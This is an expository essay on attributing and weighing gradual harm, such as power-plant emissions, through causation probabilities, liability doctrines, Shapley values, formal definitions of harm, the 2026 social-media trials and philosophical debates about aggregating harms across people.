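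Something similar could be true of the power plants. An adult's risk of dying rises by roughly 10% with each year of age, so a 0.1% rise is like being about four days older. The 20 excess deaths a year could be 20 people each losing around ten years of life, or smoke could be bringing forward all 20,020 deaths by about four days each. The total loss is roughly 200 years of life either way, but the probability of causation is 0.1% in the first case and 100% in the second.

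*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* reduces the problem to two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and their twin dies later, before the study ends. The other pair survive. Exposure caused the only death among the exposed, but the relative risk is 1, which suggests no effect, because one person died in each group.

The attributable fraction is therefore a lower bound, provided that the exposure never protects anyone and the claimant is typical of the people studied. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, concludes that a relative risk above 2 can show that causation is more likely than not, while one below 2 is inconclusive by itself. *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, objects that a similar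 argument by Parascandola depends on assuming that the additional cases exist. This objection matters in court, where the claimant has to prove the case. But assuming that there are no additional cases is also an assumption, and a safety analyst has no reason to prefer it.

Greenland and Robins don't think the etiologic fraction is suitable for every purpose either, because it ignores how much time people lose. If a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell would have killed him, the gun still caused his death, and the fraction counts it the same as if he would otherwise have lived another 70 years. For the plants, an analyst can report 20 excess deaths and about 200 years of life lost without claiming to know how many people lost those years.

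### Liability without a known culprit

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when claimants couldn't identify the source of the harm. The best-known cases involve diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that American doctors gave pregnant women from the 1940s to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer as teenagers or young women. By then few could find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made their mothers' pills, and the pills were chemically the same.

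In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a daughter to sue DES manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. A firm with 10% of the market might pay 10% of the damages to each of 1,000 women. Its total payment would equal full damages for 100 women, roughly the number its pills had harmed. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used national market shares and held that a firm that had sold DES for use in pregnancy couldn't avoid paying by proving that a particular woman's mother had taken another company's pills. This rule is hard to justify as payment for harming that woman, but it makes sense as payment for the risk the firm created.

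Market-share liability only solves the problem of identifying which defendant caused the harm. The cancer was so rare in young women that there was usually little doubt about the role of DES. The families near the plants could use market shares to divide responsibility among the operators, but they would first have to show that the plants caused the harm, which the 0.1% figure makes difficult.

Liability in proportion to risk addresses that problem by awarding each exposed person who falls ill damages multiplied by the probability of causation, however low. If a court valued a death at $10 million, each of the 20,020 bereaved families would receive about $10,000. The total would be $200 million, the value of 20 deaths, and each operator would pay a tenth of it, which gives operators the right incentive to cut emissions. The rule works badly as compensation, since 20,000 of the families would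 receive money for deaths that the smoke may have had nothing to do with, and the other 20 would receive a thousandth of what they lost. Handling the claims could also use up much of the money.

Some schemes pay in proportion to the probability of causation, within limits. British nuclear employers and unions run one that pays a quarter of full compensation when the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer reaches 20%, rising to the full amount at 50%. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), a mesothelioma case, the House of Lords went further and held that each employer who had wrongly exposed a worker to asbestos should pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament overrode this for mesothelioma within months and made each such employer liable for the full damages. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court then upheld full damages for the death of a woman whose employer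 had raised her risk by only 18% above that from asbestos in the general air, which is a relative risk of 1.18, far short of 2.

A regulator can limit a pollutant without identifying which source harmed which person. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld American limits on lead in petrol, although people also took in lead from food, water and paint. The Environmental Protection Agency could consider how much petrol added to the total and didn't have to identify anyone made ill by lead from petrol. For the ten plants, a regulator and a safety analysis both need good evidence that fine particles kill and an estimate of what the plants contribute. An operator therefore can't dismiss the 20 deaths merely because no family could win in court.

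### Dividing 20 deaths among ten plants

A regulator may still want to know how much of the total each plant should answer for. Analysts can assign every plant an equal share of the deaths or a share proportional to its emissions. They can also use each plant's marginal effect, which is the number of deaths that would be avoided if that plant alone stopped, or the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together.

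A plant's Shapley value is the number of deaths it adds when the plants start up one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In the running example, all four methods give 2 deaths per plant.

Methods of attributing harm produce different results when the harm has a threshold and the plants differ in size. Suppose one large plant emits 6 units and nine small ones emit 1 unit each, for a total of 15. The smoke kills 20 people a year if the total is at least 10 units, and nobody otherwise.

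| Method | Deaths assigned to the large plant | Deaths assigned to each small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 2 | 2 |
| Share of emissions | 8 | 1.33 |
| Marginal effect | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 12 | 0.89 |

Without the large plant, the total would fall to 9 and everyone would live, so its marginal effect is 20 deaths. Without one small plant, the total would fall only to 14, which is still over the threshold, so each small plant's marginal effect is zero. The Shapley value averages a plant's marginal effect over every order in which the ten plants could start. The large plant takes the total over the threshold if at least four small plants start before it, which happens when it is fifth or later. That is six of the ten equally likely positions, so its share is 6/10 of the 20 deaths, or 12.

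If the threshold were 9 units instead of 10, the small plants could reach it by themselves. The large plant's marginal effect would drop from 20 deaths to zero, and no plant would be responsible for any deaths by this measure. The other three methods would give the same answers as before. Since nobody is likely to know a real threshold that precisely, the marginal effect is an unreliable basis for dividing responsibility.

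It is still the right number for deciding whether to close or clean up one plant while the others carry on. The analyst should also calculate it for groups, since closing any six of the small plants would save all 20 people. Dividing the cost of a remedy in proportion to emissions is simple and easy to audit, but the shares need adjusting if one plant's smoke blows over a city and another's out to sea. The Shapley value accounts for thresholds, but for ten plants it requires a death estimate for each of 1,024 combinations, most of which will never occur. Equal shares are hard to defend unless the plants are alike, because an operator could halve its share by replacing two plants with one that emitted as much as both.

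### A formal definition of harm

All these methods assume that the analyst already knows what counts as harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition precise enough for an autonomous system to use. An act harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse for that person than a default level of wellbeing, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

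The default serves as the baseline, and someone has to choose it. In one example, an AI system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital says that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes of the same policy. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about the default.

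Their notion of cause is broader than the "but for" test. An act can count as a cause if changing it, while keeping some other facts as they actually were, would have changed the outcome. They imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The drone still caused the deaths, because if we hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have lived without the bombing.

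Several acts can also be a cause together. Stopping any four plants wouldn't save the resident who dies if six or more are running, but stopping any five would, so the emissions of any five plants are together a cause of that death. By the same reasoning, every plant is part of a cause of each of the 20 deaths, including the 18 for which no plant is a "but for" cause. This supports holding the operators responsible together, but it doesn't determine how to divide the deaths among them.

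Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, then turn the definition into a number:

Harm = the default or the value of the better alternative, whichever is lower, minus the value of the actual outcome

The harm is never less than zero. Suppose a waiter normally gets a $20 tip on a $100 bill, but Alice has only $5 with her and leaves $1. The harm is $4, because $5 was the most she could have left. Similarly, an operator's emissions count as harm only if there was a feasible alternative, such as a filter.

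The harm attributed to a system can change with the alternatives it is compared with, even when the number of deaths stays the same. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 20% die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens, Beard and Thompson, who proposed a rival definition of harm, compare each treatment with no treatment and conclude that Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would otherwise have recovered. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other. Four-fifths of the patients who die under Treatment 1 would have survived under Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, or 20% of patients. An operator who compares a plant only with the dirtier one it replaced is limiting the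 alternatives in the way that put Treatment 1's harm at zero.

### Why they don't simply add up the harm

Beckers and colleagues give several reasons for caution about measuring harm to a society by adding up everyone's expected harm. Adding assumes that a unit of harm to one person matters as much as a unit to another. It also ignores who bears the harm. They argue that most of us would judge a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 differently if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were picked by chance.

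Their solution is to add up the harm, then add a penalty if any group on a list drawn up in advance suffers much more than average. The ten plants would incur no penalty if everyone in the region bore the same extra risk, but probably would if all the smoke settled on one village of 2,000 people. This seems a sensible addition to a safety analysis, provided the analyst reports the penalty separately from the number of deaths.

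Beckers and colleagues' treatment of small risks is less suitable. Suppose driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and driving 20% slower halves it. If life is valued highly enough, the slower speed has the lower expected harm, but most people prefer the faster one. They account for this by using a weighting function that treats the tiny probability as zero. They note that people can also give small risks too much weight, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001 and more died as a result.

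Such weights may describe how people feel about risks, but using them to count deaths repeats the mistake of Parfit's nuclear engineers. An analyst could then judge each of the ten plants harmless but all ten together harmful.

### The social media trials

In 2026, an American jury had to answer these questions about a product that may do harm through years of ordinary use. A 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, but Meta (Instagram) and Google (YouTube) did not.

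In rulings before the trial, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) allowed an expert, Kara Bagot, to testify that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling could cause harm of this kind. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, accepted this evidence of general causation against several companies because their platforms shared the features. She left specific causation to the jury.

The jurors also had to separate the design of the apps from what other users had posted on them, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. Calvert (2026) explains in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* that they could count only harm from features of the apps' design or operation. This distinction is hard to draw in one person's life, because endless scrolling has no effect without content.

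The companies blamed other causes, pointing to divorce and verbal abuse in K.G.M.'s family, trouble at school and social struggles, according to the legal news service MLex. Meta's lawyer put the "but for" test to the jurors by asking, according to the law firm Barclay Damon, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?" YouTube's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s use of YouTube had peaked when she was young and then declined, which was in effect an argument about YouTube's share of the harm.

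On 25 March the jury found against both companies. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), the jurors answered separately that each company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm". Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that they awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The jurors weren't asked to estimate how much of her illness she would have had anyway, and they could find a factor substantial without giving it a probability.

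Kuhl refused a new trial in June. Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so a higher court could still overturn the verdict. The next two test cases ended before trial when the teenagers settled or dropped their claims (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). A second trial, with two more teenagers, began in late October. Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). By then only K.G.M.'s case had produced a jury verdict on whether the apps had harmed a particular young person.

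Governments obtained much larger sums by suing on behalf of whole populations. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The same month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for young people's treatment services, as the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports. These services can help young people without anyone having to prove which of them Instagram made ill. But the settlement with the states doesn't establish that Meta caused the harm, and its size partly reflects what Meta would pay to avoid more trials.

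### Many models, vulnerable users and feedback loops

A person may use several AI products, and several companies may have shaped each one. One company trains the model, another builds an app around it and writes its instructions, and a third may sell it to a school. Dividing responsibility by market share would work poorly because chatbots, unlike chemically identical pills, can affect the same person differently. For example, one may flatter a distressed user while another suggests calling a friend.

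Chat logs make some of this attribution easier. If a company has kept them, an investigator can find out which product gave each reply, whereas most DES daughters could never find out which company made the drug their mothers took. The investigator can also rerun a conversation with a different model, or with the app's memory switched off, and see whether the reply changes. This helps separate the developer's contribution to each reply from the app maker's, but it doesn't show what the user would have done after a different reply.

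When systems share a model, the deaths attributed to each party can also add up to more than the actual total. Suppose the ten plants' controllers all run on the same model, and a change to that model would halve every plant's emissions. The developer could prevent 10 deaths a year by making the change, and each operator could prevent 2 by shutting down. Those figures add up to 30, although only 20 people die each year. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain why this isn't a mistake in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. Most illnesses need several component causes to act together, and removing any one of them prevents the case, so the shares due to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

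The same point applies to users with existing problems. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, whose criticism of the K.G.M. verdict Calvert quotes, said that she had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child and that most children who use social media have no severe problems. Even if both statements are true, the apps could still have harmed her. Suppose there are 10,000 teenagers, 1,000 of whom have a history of abuse. Of these 1,000, 100 become depressed without an app and 200 with it. Of the other 9,000, 90 become depressed with or without it. The app causes 100 cases, all among teenagers who were already vulnerable.

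In this example, the relative risk is 2 for the vulnerable group but only about 1.5 (290/190) for everyone combined. An analyst who studied only the average would underestimate the danger to the people most affected. Attributing their depression entirely to the abuse would miss 100 avoidable cases.

Cause and effect can also run in both directions. People may feel worse because they use a chatbot, and use it more because they feel worse. Suppose each one-point drop in someone's mood leads to an extra hour of use, and each extra hour lowers their mood by another half a point. A bad week that would have lowered their mood by 2 points now lowers it by:

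2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 points

The bad week started the decline, but half of it wouldn't have happened without the chatbot. Comparing heavy users with light ones can't separate the two effects. An experiment that assigns everyone a fixed number of hours could measure the half-point loss per hour, but it would prevent people from using the chatbot more as their mood fell, and that extra use doubles the harm. To estimate the full effect, the analyst also needs to know how much more people use the chatbot after a bad week, and only the company that runs it may have those records.

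## Weighing gradual harm against accidents

The ten plants together cause 1 expected death a year through explosions and 20 through emissions. If every death counts equally, the emissions are 20 times as bad. An operator who wants to prioritize accidents must either give a death from an explosion more than 20 times the weight of a death from emissions, or justify leaving emissions deaths out of the comparison.

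### A small harm or a small risk

One reason for leaving gradual harms out of a safety analysis is that trivial harms to individuals don't add up to a tragedy. But a small harm to each of many people is different from a small risk to each that kills a few of them. If smoke gave each of 2 million people a cough for one day, everyone would suffer only a little.

The emissions in the example raise each resident's chance of dying within the year by only 1 in 100,000. Among the 2,000,000 residents, the harm falls entirely on the twenty who lose years of life.

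A real analyst may be less sure of this, because death rates can't rule out that the smoke instead brings every death forward by about four days. That would be a small harm to many people, so the analyst also needs to know how to treat small harms.

### Can enough headaches outweigh a death?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example of small harms that seem not to add up. A technician is stuck in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think it should do so at once, however many millions are watching.

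Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. In his original version, people could object only on their own behalf, and each objection was compared with the strongest single objection on the other side. The technician's objection prevailed because the viewers couldn't add theirs together.

The same rule causes trouble when the harms are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from John Taurek in which the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. If the five can't pool their objections, the lifeguard could just as reasonably decide by tossing a coin. By that reasoning, 20 deaths from smoke would be no worse than one from an explosion.

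In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier ban on adding up different people's claims a mistake. Suppose a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others. The lone swimmer's reason to want rescue balances that of one of the five, but nothing balances the reasons of the other four. Each of the five could therefore reject a principle that let the lifeguard save the one instead.

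Scanlon now explains the transmitter room case by asking which reasons are relevant to the decision. The station has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, so it should consider them when it schedules maintenance. But that expectation gives them no claim against a technician in great pain, so the station has no viewers' claims to add up against his. Scanlon concedes that relevance is broadly a moral question and that he has no general account of it. His answer is plausible for the technician, but it doesn't give an analyst a size below which a harm stops counting.

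Alastair Norcross defends adding up even the smallest harms. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues as follows:

1. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations.
2. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on down to broken ankles and then sprained ones.
3. Some number of sprained ankles is less bad than some larger number of mild headaches.
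4. If "less bad than" is transitive, one death is less bad than some number of mild headaches.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject transitivity or say which step of the argument is false. Rejecting the first step means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts anyone seriously believes that.

Norcross's argument shows only that some number of headaches would outweigh a death, and that number may be enormous. Suppose a mild headache lasting an hour is as bad as losing three minutes of life. A worker who dies 40 years early loses about 350,000 hours, which equals about 7 million such headaches. Even if the smoke gave every resident of the region one of these headaches, it would do less harm than one fatal accident. An analyst can therefore accept Norcross's conclusion without letting headaches influence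 the verdict much.

### Counting only harms of similar size

Many philosophers want a view between Norcross's and a ban on adding up harms across people. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements, that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, and that we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

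*On Limited Aggregation* describes a principle under which everyone with something at stake has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more that person would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under this principle, we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, defends the cut-off by arguing that we should count a claim only if we could sympathise with someone who put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid being bedridden for life, but not with someone who would do so to avoid a headache.

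The cut-off has an odd effect when an analyst combines decisions. Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to keep a leg 40, and a claim to avoid a broken arm 10. A claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Decision | Option A prevents | Option B prevents | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 deaths (200) | 1 death (100) | A |
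| Second | 50 broken arms (500) | 11 lost legs (440) | A |
| Both together | 2 deaths and 50 broken arms (200, because the arms no longer count) | 1 death and 11 lost legs (540) | B |

Option A is better in each decision taken separately, but option B is better if someone makes both decisions at once. The broken arms counted against lost legs, but they no longer count once option B also prevents a death.

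The philosopher Joe Horton argues that every such view faces either this kind of problem or another. On some versions, a losing group can overtake a winning one even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, denies that this is fatal. It would still be awkward for a regulator, because the verdict on a plant could depend on which other decisions were assessed with it.

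None of this is a reason to exclude the smoke deaths. A claim to avoid death by smoke is roughly as strong as a claim to avoid death in an explosion, so Voorhoeve's principle would count all 20.

### When the same choice comes round again

Derek Parfit, whose torturers appeared earlier, argued that ignoring small harms can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute. A year contains 525,600 minutes. In a community of just over a million people, say 1,051,200, we make this choice once in favour of each person:

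- Each person gains one year, or 525,600 minutes.
- Each person misses one minute every time the choice favours someone else, or about 1,051,200 minutes in all, which is two years.
- Each person therefore ends up with one year less than if we had chosen the minutes every time.

The rule seems to protect the person with most at stake, but everyone loses by it, including each person it favoured.

A critic could reply that acts that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as when someone takes fifty doses of a painkiller in an hour. But the effect of each dose depends on the other doses, while an extra minute of life is worth about the same however often we make the choice. The critic has a stronger case if some people never get a turn at receiving the year. Parfit's conclusion that everyone loses requires everyone to get a turn, and if the same few people always received the year, they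 would gain from the rule.

The argument applies to the possibility that smoke brings every death forward by four days. If fifty sources of pollution each took four days from everyone's life, and a regulator dismissed each loss as trivial, everyone would lose 200 days.

Parfit (1978) offers another explanation in *Innumerate Ethics* for why people refuse to add up small harms. He suggests that they want to help whoever would be worst off, and tests this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. The single person faces the greater harm but would end up no worse off than any of the others. If we hesitate, we cared about who was worst off, not about the size of one person's loss. That concern gives an analyst a reason to record who suffers a harm and how well off they were before, but no reason to leave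 out small harms.

It also matters whether small harms fall on the same people. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, makes the shocks in Parfit's example just perceptible and compares the torturers, who all shock the same thousand people, with a thousand "Inflictors", who each shock a different thousand. The number of shocks is the same, but the Inflictors leave a million people in faint pain and nobody in agony. McMahan thinks the Inflictors act less wrongly because none of them contributes to anything worse than a faint pain.

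An analyst should add up each person's harm over time and across sources before comparing people. Scanlon makes a similar point about pollution, where many people's trivial acts can build up into a serious burden on one person.

### Judging the risk beforehand or the deaths afterwards

A different problem is whether to judge small risks by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (*ex ante*) or by what happens to the people who turn out to be unlucky (*ex post*). The philosopher Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* approach. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example and criticises his view.

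A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed, but it can't work for 1,000 others, and we already know who they are.

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives each child 8, while Vaccine 2 gives each an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Someone choosing for any one child alone would pick Vaccine 2. Frick concludes that we should pick it for all of them, because we could then tell each child that we had done what was best for them at the time.

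Vaccines 2 and 3 will each kill about 1,000 children. Someone who judges only by outcomes and compares the worst-affected individuals will reject both, because a child who dies loses more than a child who loses the use of a leg. Frick rejects only Vaccine 3, because its 1,000 victims have no chance of benefiting, so nobody could tell them that it was in their interest.

Suppose dirty fuel at the ten plants saves each resident $150 a year. If preventing a statistical death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $100, so each resident comes out $50 ahead. On Frick's view, the operators could justify the emissions to everyone. Judged by the outcome, 20 people die so that others can save $150, and their objection to dirty fuel is much stronger than any survivor's objection to cleaner fuel. But applying this standard strictly would also rule out Vaccine 2, which every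 child has reason to want.

Judging by prospects can reverse the ranking of accidents and emissions. If the same ten people always staff a plant, each has a 1 in 100 chance a year of dying in an explosion, which is 1,000 times a resident's added risk from smoke. Someone who puts the strongest individual complaint first would prevent the explosions before the emissions, saving 1 expected life a year instead of 20. That preference depends on how concentrated the risk is, not on how suddenly people die. If all the smoke settled on the village of 2,000, each villager would also face a 1 in 100 risk a year and have as strong a complaint as a worker.

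Rüger objects that Frick's view makes the right choice depend too much on what we happen to know. In Rüger's example, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 made of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigured faces and a wellbeing of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should spare her.

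Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected wellbeing of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Shooting at the others gives each about 9.52. On Frick's view, killing the person in the weak box is now preferable. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that acceptable when the death and the injuries are the same as before.

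A similar problem would arise near the plants if smoke killed only people with a certain undiagnosed lung condition. Before anyone tested for it, the operators could point to a 1 in 100,000 risk for each resident. After a test, some residents would know they faced a far greater danger, and the same emissions could become unacceptable. This would give the operators a reason not to pay for the test. Frick requires them to make a reasonable effort to find out, but accepts that a test may cost too much.

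*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes using each person's objective risk instead of the risk as far as anyone knows. Residents with the lung condition would then have a strong complaint even before a test. But Rüger points out that objective chances may not exist at the physical level, and an analyst would have trouble measuring them if they did.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another difficulty for Frick's view, arguing that judging by prospects can't explain why victims of risky but useful activities should receive compensation. If the emissions improved everyone's prospects, the families of the 20 who died seem to have no complaint. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues more generally that the approach works only in a small set of stylised cases that are rare outside philosophy.

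These objections are good reasons not to rely on prospects alone, but the vaccine example shows that prospects matter. An analyst can report both the expected number of deaths and the highest risk any one person bears. For the plants, emissions cause more expected deaths, while explosions expose the person most at risk to a greater chance of death.

### Known and unknown victims

People often spend far more to rescue a trapped worker than to prevent the death of somebody they can't name. If this preference is justified, it might seem to favour accident victims over those who die from smoke.

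The philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler consider whether to spend limited money on treating people with HIV or on prevention, which could save more lives overall. They argue that since all lives have equal worth, there is no moral basis for favouring the patients whom doctors can identify. Frick, in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, questions whether equal worth settles the matter, because a patient who will die without treatment has a great deal to gain from it, while prevention slightly improves the prospects of many people.

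Norcross, who would side with Brock and Wikler here, imagines that accidents at power plants have killed almost everyone in New York City. In one version, the governor orders soldiers to record the survivors' names and kill them. In the other, he has a hydrogen bomb dropped on the city, so that nobody will know who survived. The killings are no less wrong when the victims are unknown. Norcross thinks that names affect our sympathy, as when donations pour in for one sick child on television, but don't make that child's life more valuable.

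His example is convincing about whether unknown victims count, but it doesn't refute Frick's point about how much each person stands to gain from help, since each of the governor's victims is certain to die.

Much of this dispute does not matter for a safety analysis, because the analyst does the work before anyone dies. At that point, no one knows which workers an explosion will kill next year or which residents smoke will kill. The workers become identified victims only once an explosion has trapped them, and by then rescuers, not analysts, must decide how much to spend on saving them.

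### Reasons to give accidents extra weight

An explosion kills ten people at once, and many people think this is worse than ten separate deaths. If an analyst squared the number of deaths in each event, an explosion would count as 100 deaths. With one explosion expected every ten years, explosions would count as 10 deaths a year, still half the toll from emissions.

Such a weighting could also lead a regulator to accept 50 separate deaths to prevent one accident that kills ten. Deaths at the same moment can do further damage, for instance by overwhelming a hospital or leaving a child without either parent. Hospital overload depends on how quickly the harm occurs, but the analyst can list it as a separate loss without counting each death more than once.

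A disaster can also damage institutions. After an explosion, the public might lose trust in the regulator, or the government might close all ten plants and cause power cuts. Such damage depends on how visible and how large the harm is, and slow harm can cause it too once people find out. The American asbestos company Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims over diseases that had taken decades to develop.

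Irreversibility is a better reason to care about speed. Past deaths can't be undone in either case, but a regulator who discovers an emissions problem after five years can order filters and prevent later deaths, whereas nobody can stop an explosion halfway through. This is only an advantage if somebody is measuring the pollution, because the problem would take about 200 years to show up in the death register.

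Some accidents could do irreversible harm on a much larger scale. Suppose the region faced a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that killed all 2 million residents. The expected toll would be 20 deaths a year, and each resident's added risk would be the same as from the smoke. The risk of this accident would still be worse than the smoke, because the accident would also destroy the region's institutions and prevent later generations from being born there. But a pollutant that slowly made everyone infertile could do much of the same damage, so this is a reason to give weight to the scale of a harm rather than its speed.

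People may dread explosions more than smoke. Fear is unpleasant, so it belongs in the analysis, but as a small harm to many people. Anyone who thinks headaches can't outweigh a death can't consistently think that worry outweighs 19 deaths. People also don't reliably dread sudden harms more than slow ones, since many fear low doses of radiation, whose effects can take decades to appear.

Age may matter more than any of these. If a worker who dies in an explosion would have lived another 40 years, and each resident who dies from smoke loses ten, then explosions take 40 years of life annually and emissions take 200. The ratio of emissions harm to explosion harm is 20 to 1 when counted in deaths, but 5 to 1 when counted in years of life. This difference comes from the victims' ages and not from how quickly the harm occurs, since a slow disease can kill young people and an accident can kill old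 people.

### Reasons to give gradual harm extra weight

Workers at a plant usually know that it could explode, and they are paid for taking that risk, but people downwind may never have agreed to breathe its pollution. Norcross makes this point about higher speed limits, which increase pollution as well as crashes and so can kill people who never go near a car. He also doubts that voting amounts to consent, because children can't vote and speed limits are rarely an election issue.

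Consent depends on who bears the harm, though, not on how fast it arrives. A factory worker may knowingly accept years of breathing dust, while an explosion may kill a passerby who hadn't agreed to the risk. Workers also don't always have much choice about where they work.

Exposure to pollution is often unequal, and people with little money may be unable to move away. The harm is worse if it falls repeatedly on the same people or on those who were already badly off. Harm from accidents can be just as unequal, as it is for the ten people who staff each plant, so the analyst should look at who is harmed in both cases.

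Emissions also have no natural end. Over 30 years, the plants' smoke would kill 600 people. But the plants could explode in any of those years, and the expected death toll from explosions over the same period is 30, so the ratio is still 20 to 1. A yearly estimate already accounts for duration, so giving each death from gradual harm extra weight would count duration twice.

Harm can also become irreversible because it is detected late, and this does depend on timing. Suppose the smoke caused a disease that killed people 20 years after exposure, and the regulator acted as soon as the first deaths appeared. People would already have been exposed for 20 years, and about 400 would still die even if the plants stopped emitting that day. The analyst should add those 400 deaths to the estimated harm from waiting, which is a reason to act early rather than to count each death as more than one.

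### Lives saved and lives lost

The operators could also argue that their plants save more people than they kill. Suppose the plants' electricity prevents 50 deaths a year by keeping hospitals and heating running, and their emissions cause a gross harm of 20 deaths a year. The plants then save a net 30 lives a year, before counting explosions.

If the electricity and the smoke reach everyone equally, the electricity lowers each resident's yearly risk of death by 2.5 in 100,000 and the smoke raises it by 1 in 100,000. Everyone's prospects improve, so the operators can give each person a reason to accept the plants. If the plants instead sell all their electricity to a neighbouring region, the people who breathe the smoke get only the added risk. The net effect on deaths across the two regions is the same, but the plants are much harder to justify to the people downwind.

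Even when everyone's prospects improve, the people the plants kill are generally not the people their electricity saves. According to an online guide to the *separateness of persons* objection to utilitarianism, a benefit to one person may outweigh a harm to another but doesn't cancel it, and we should still regret the harm for the sake of the person who suffered it. On this view, saving 50 lives may justify running the plants, but the plants have still killed 20 people.

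Keating goes further in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, arguing that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits. He bases this on autonomy, because serious physical harm prevents people from pursuing almost any aim. The argument is strong when the benefit is a cheaper electricity bill, but weaker when the benefit is keeping people alive, since someone who freezes to death can't pursue any aims either.

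Many people think it is worse to kill than to let die. If they are right, the plants in this example are still justified as long as causing a death is less than 2.5 times (50/20) as bad as failing to prevent one. Norcross argues that the difference can't be unlimited, because then it would be worse to kill one person than to let everyone die, including that person.

The operators face this dilemma only if they can't have the electricity without the smoke. Suppose an affordable filter would remove 90% of the emissions and leave the power supply unchanged. It would prevent 18 of the 20 deaths, and the electricity would still save 50 lives. Saving those 50 people can't justify the 18 deaths, because it doesn't require leaving the filter out.

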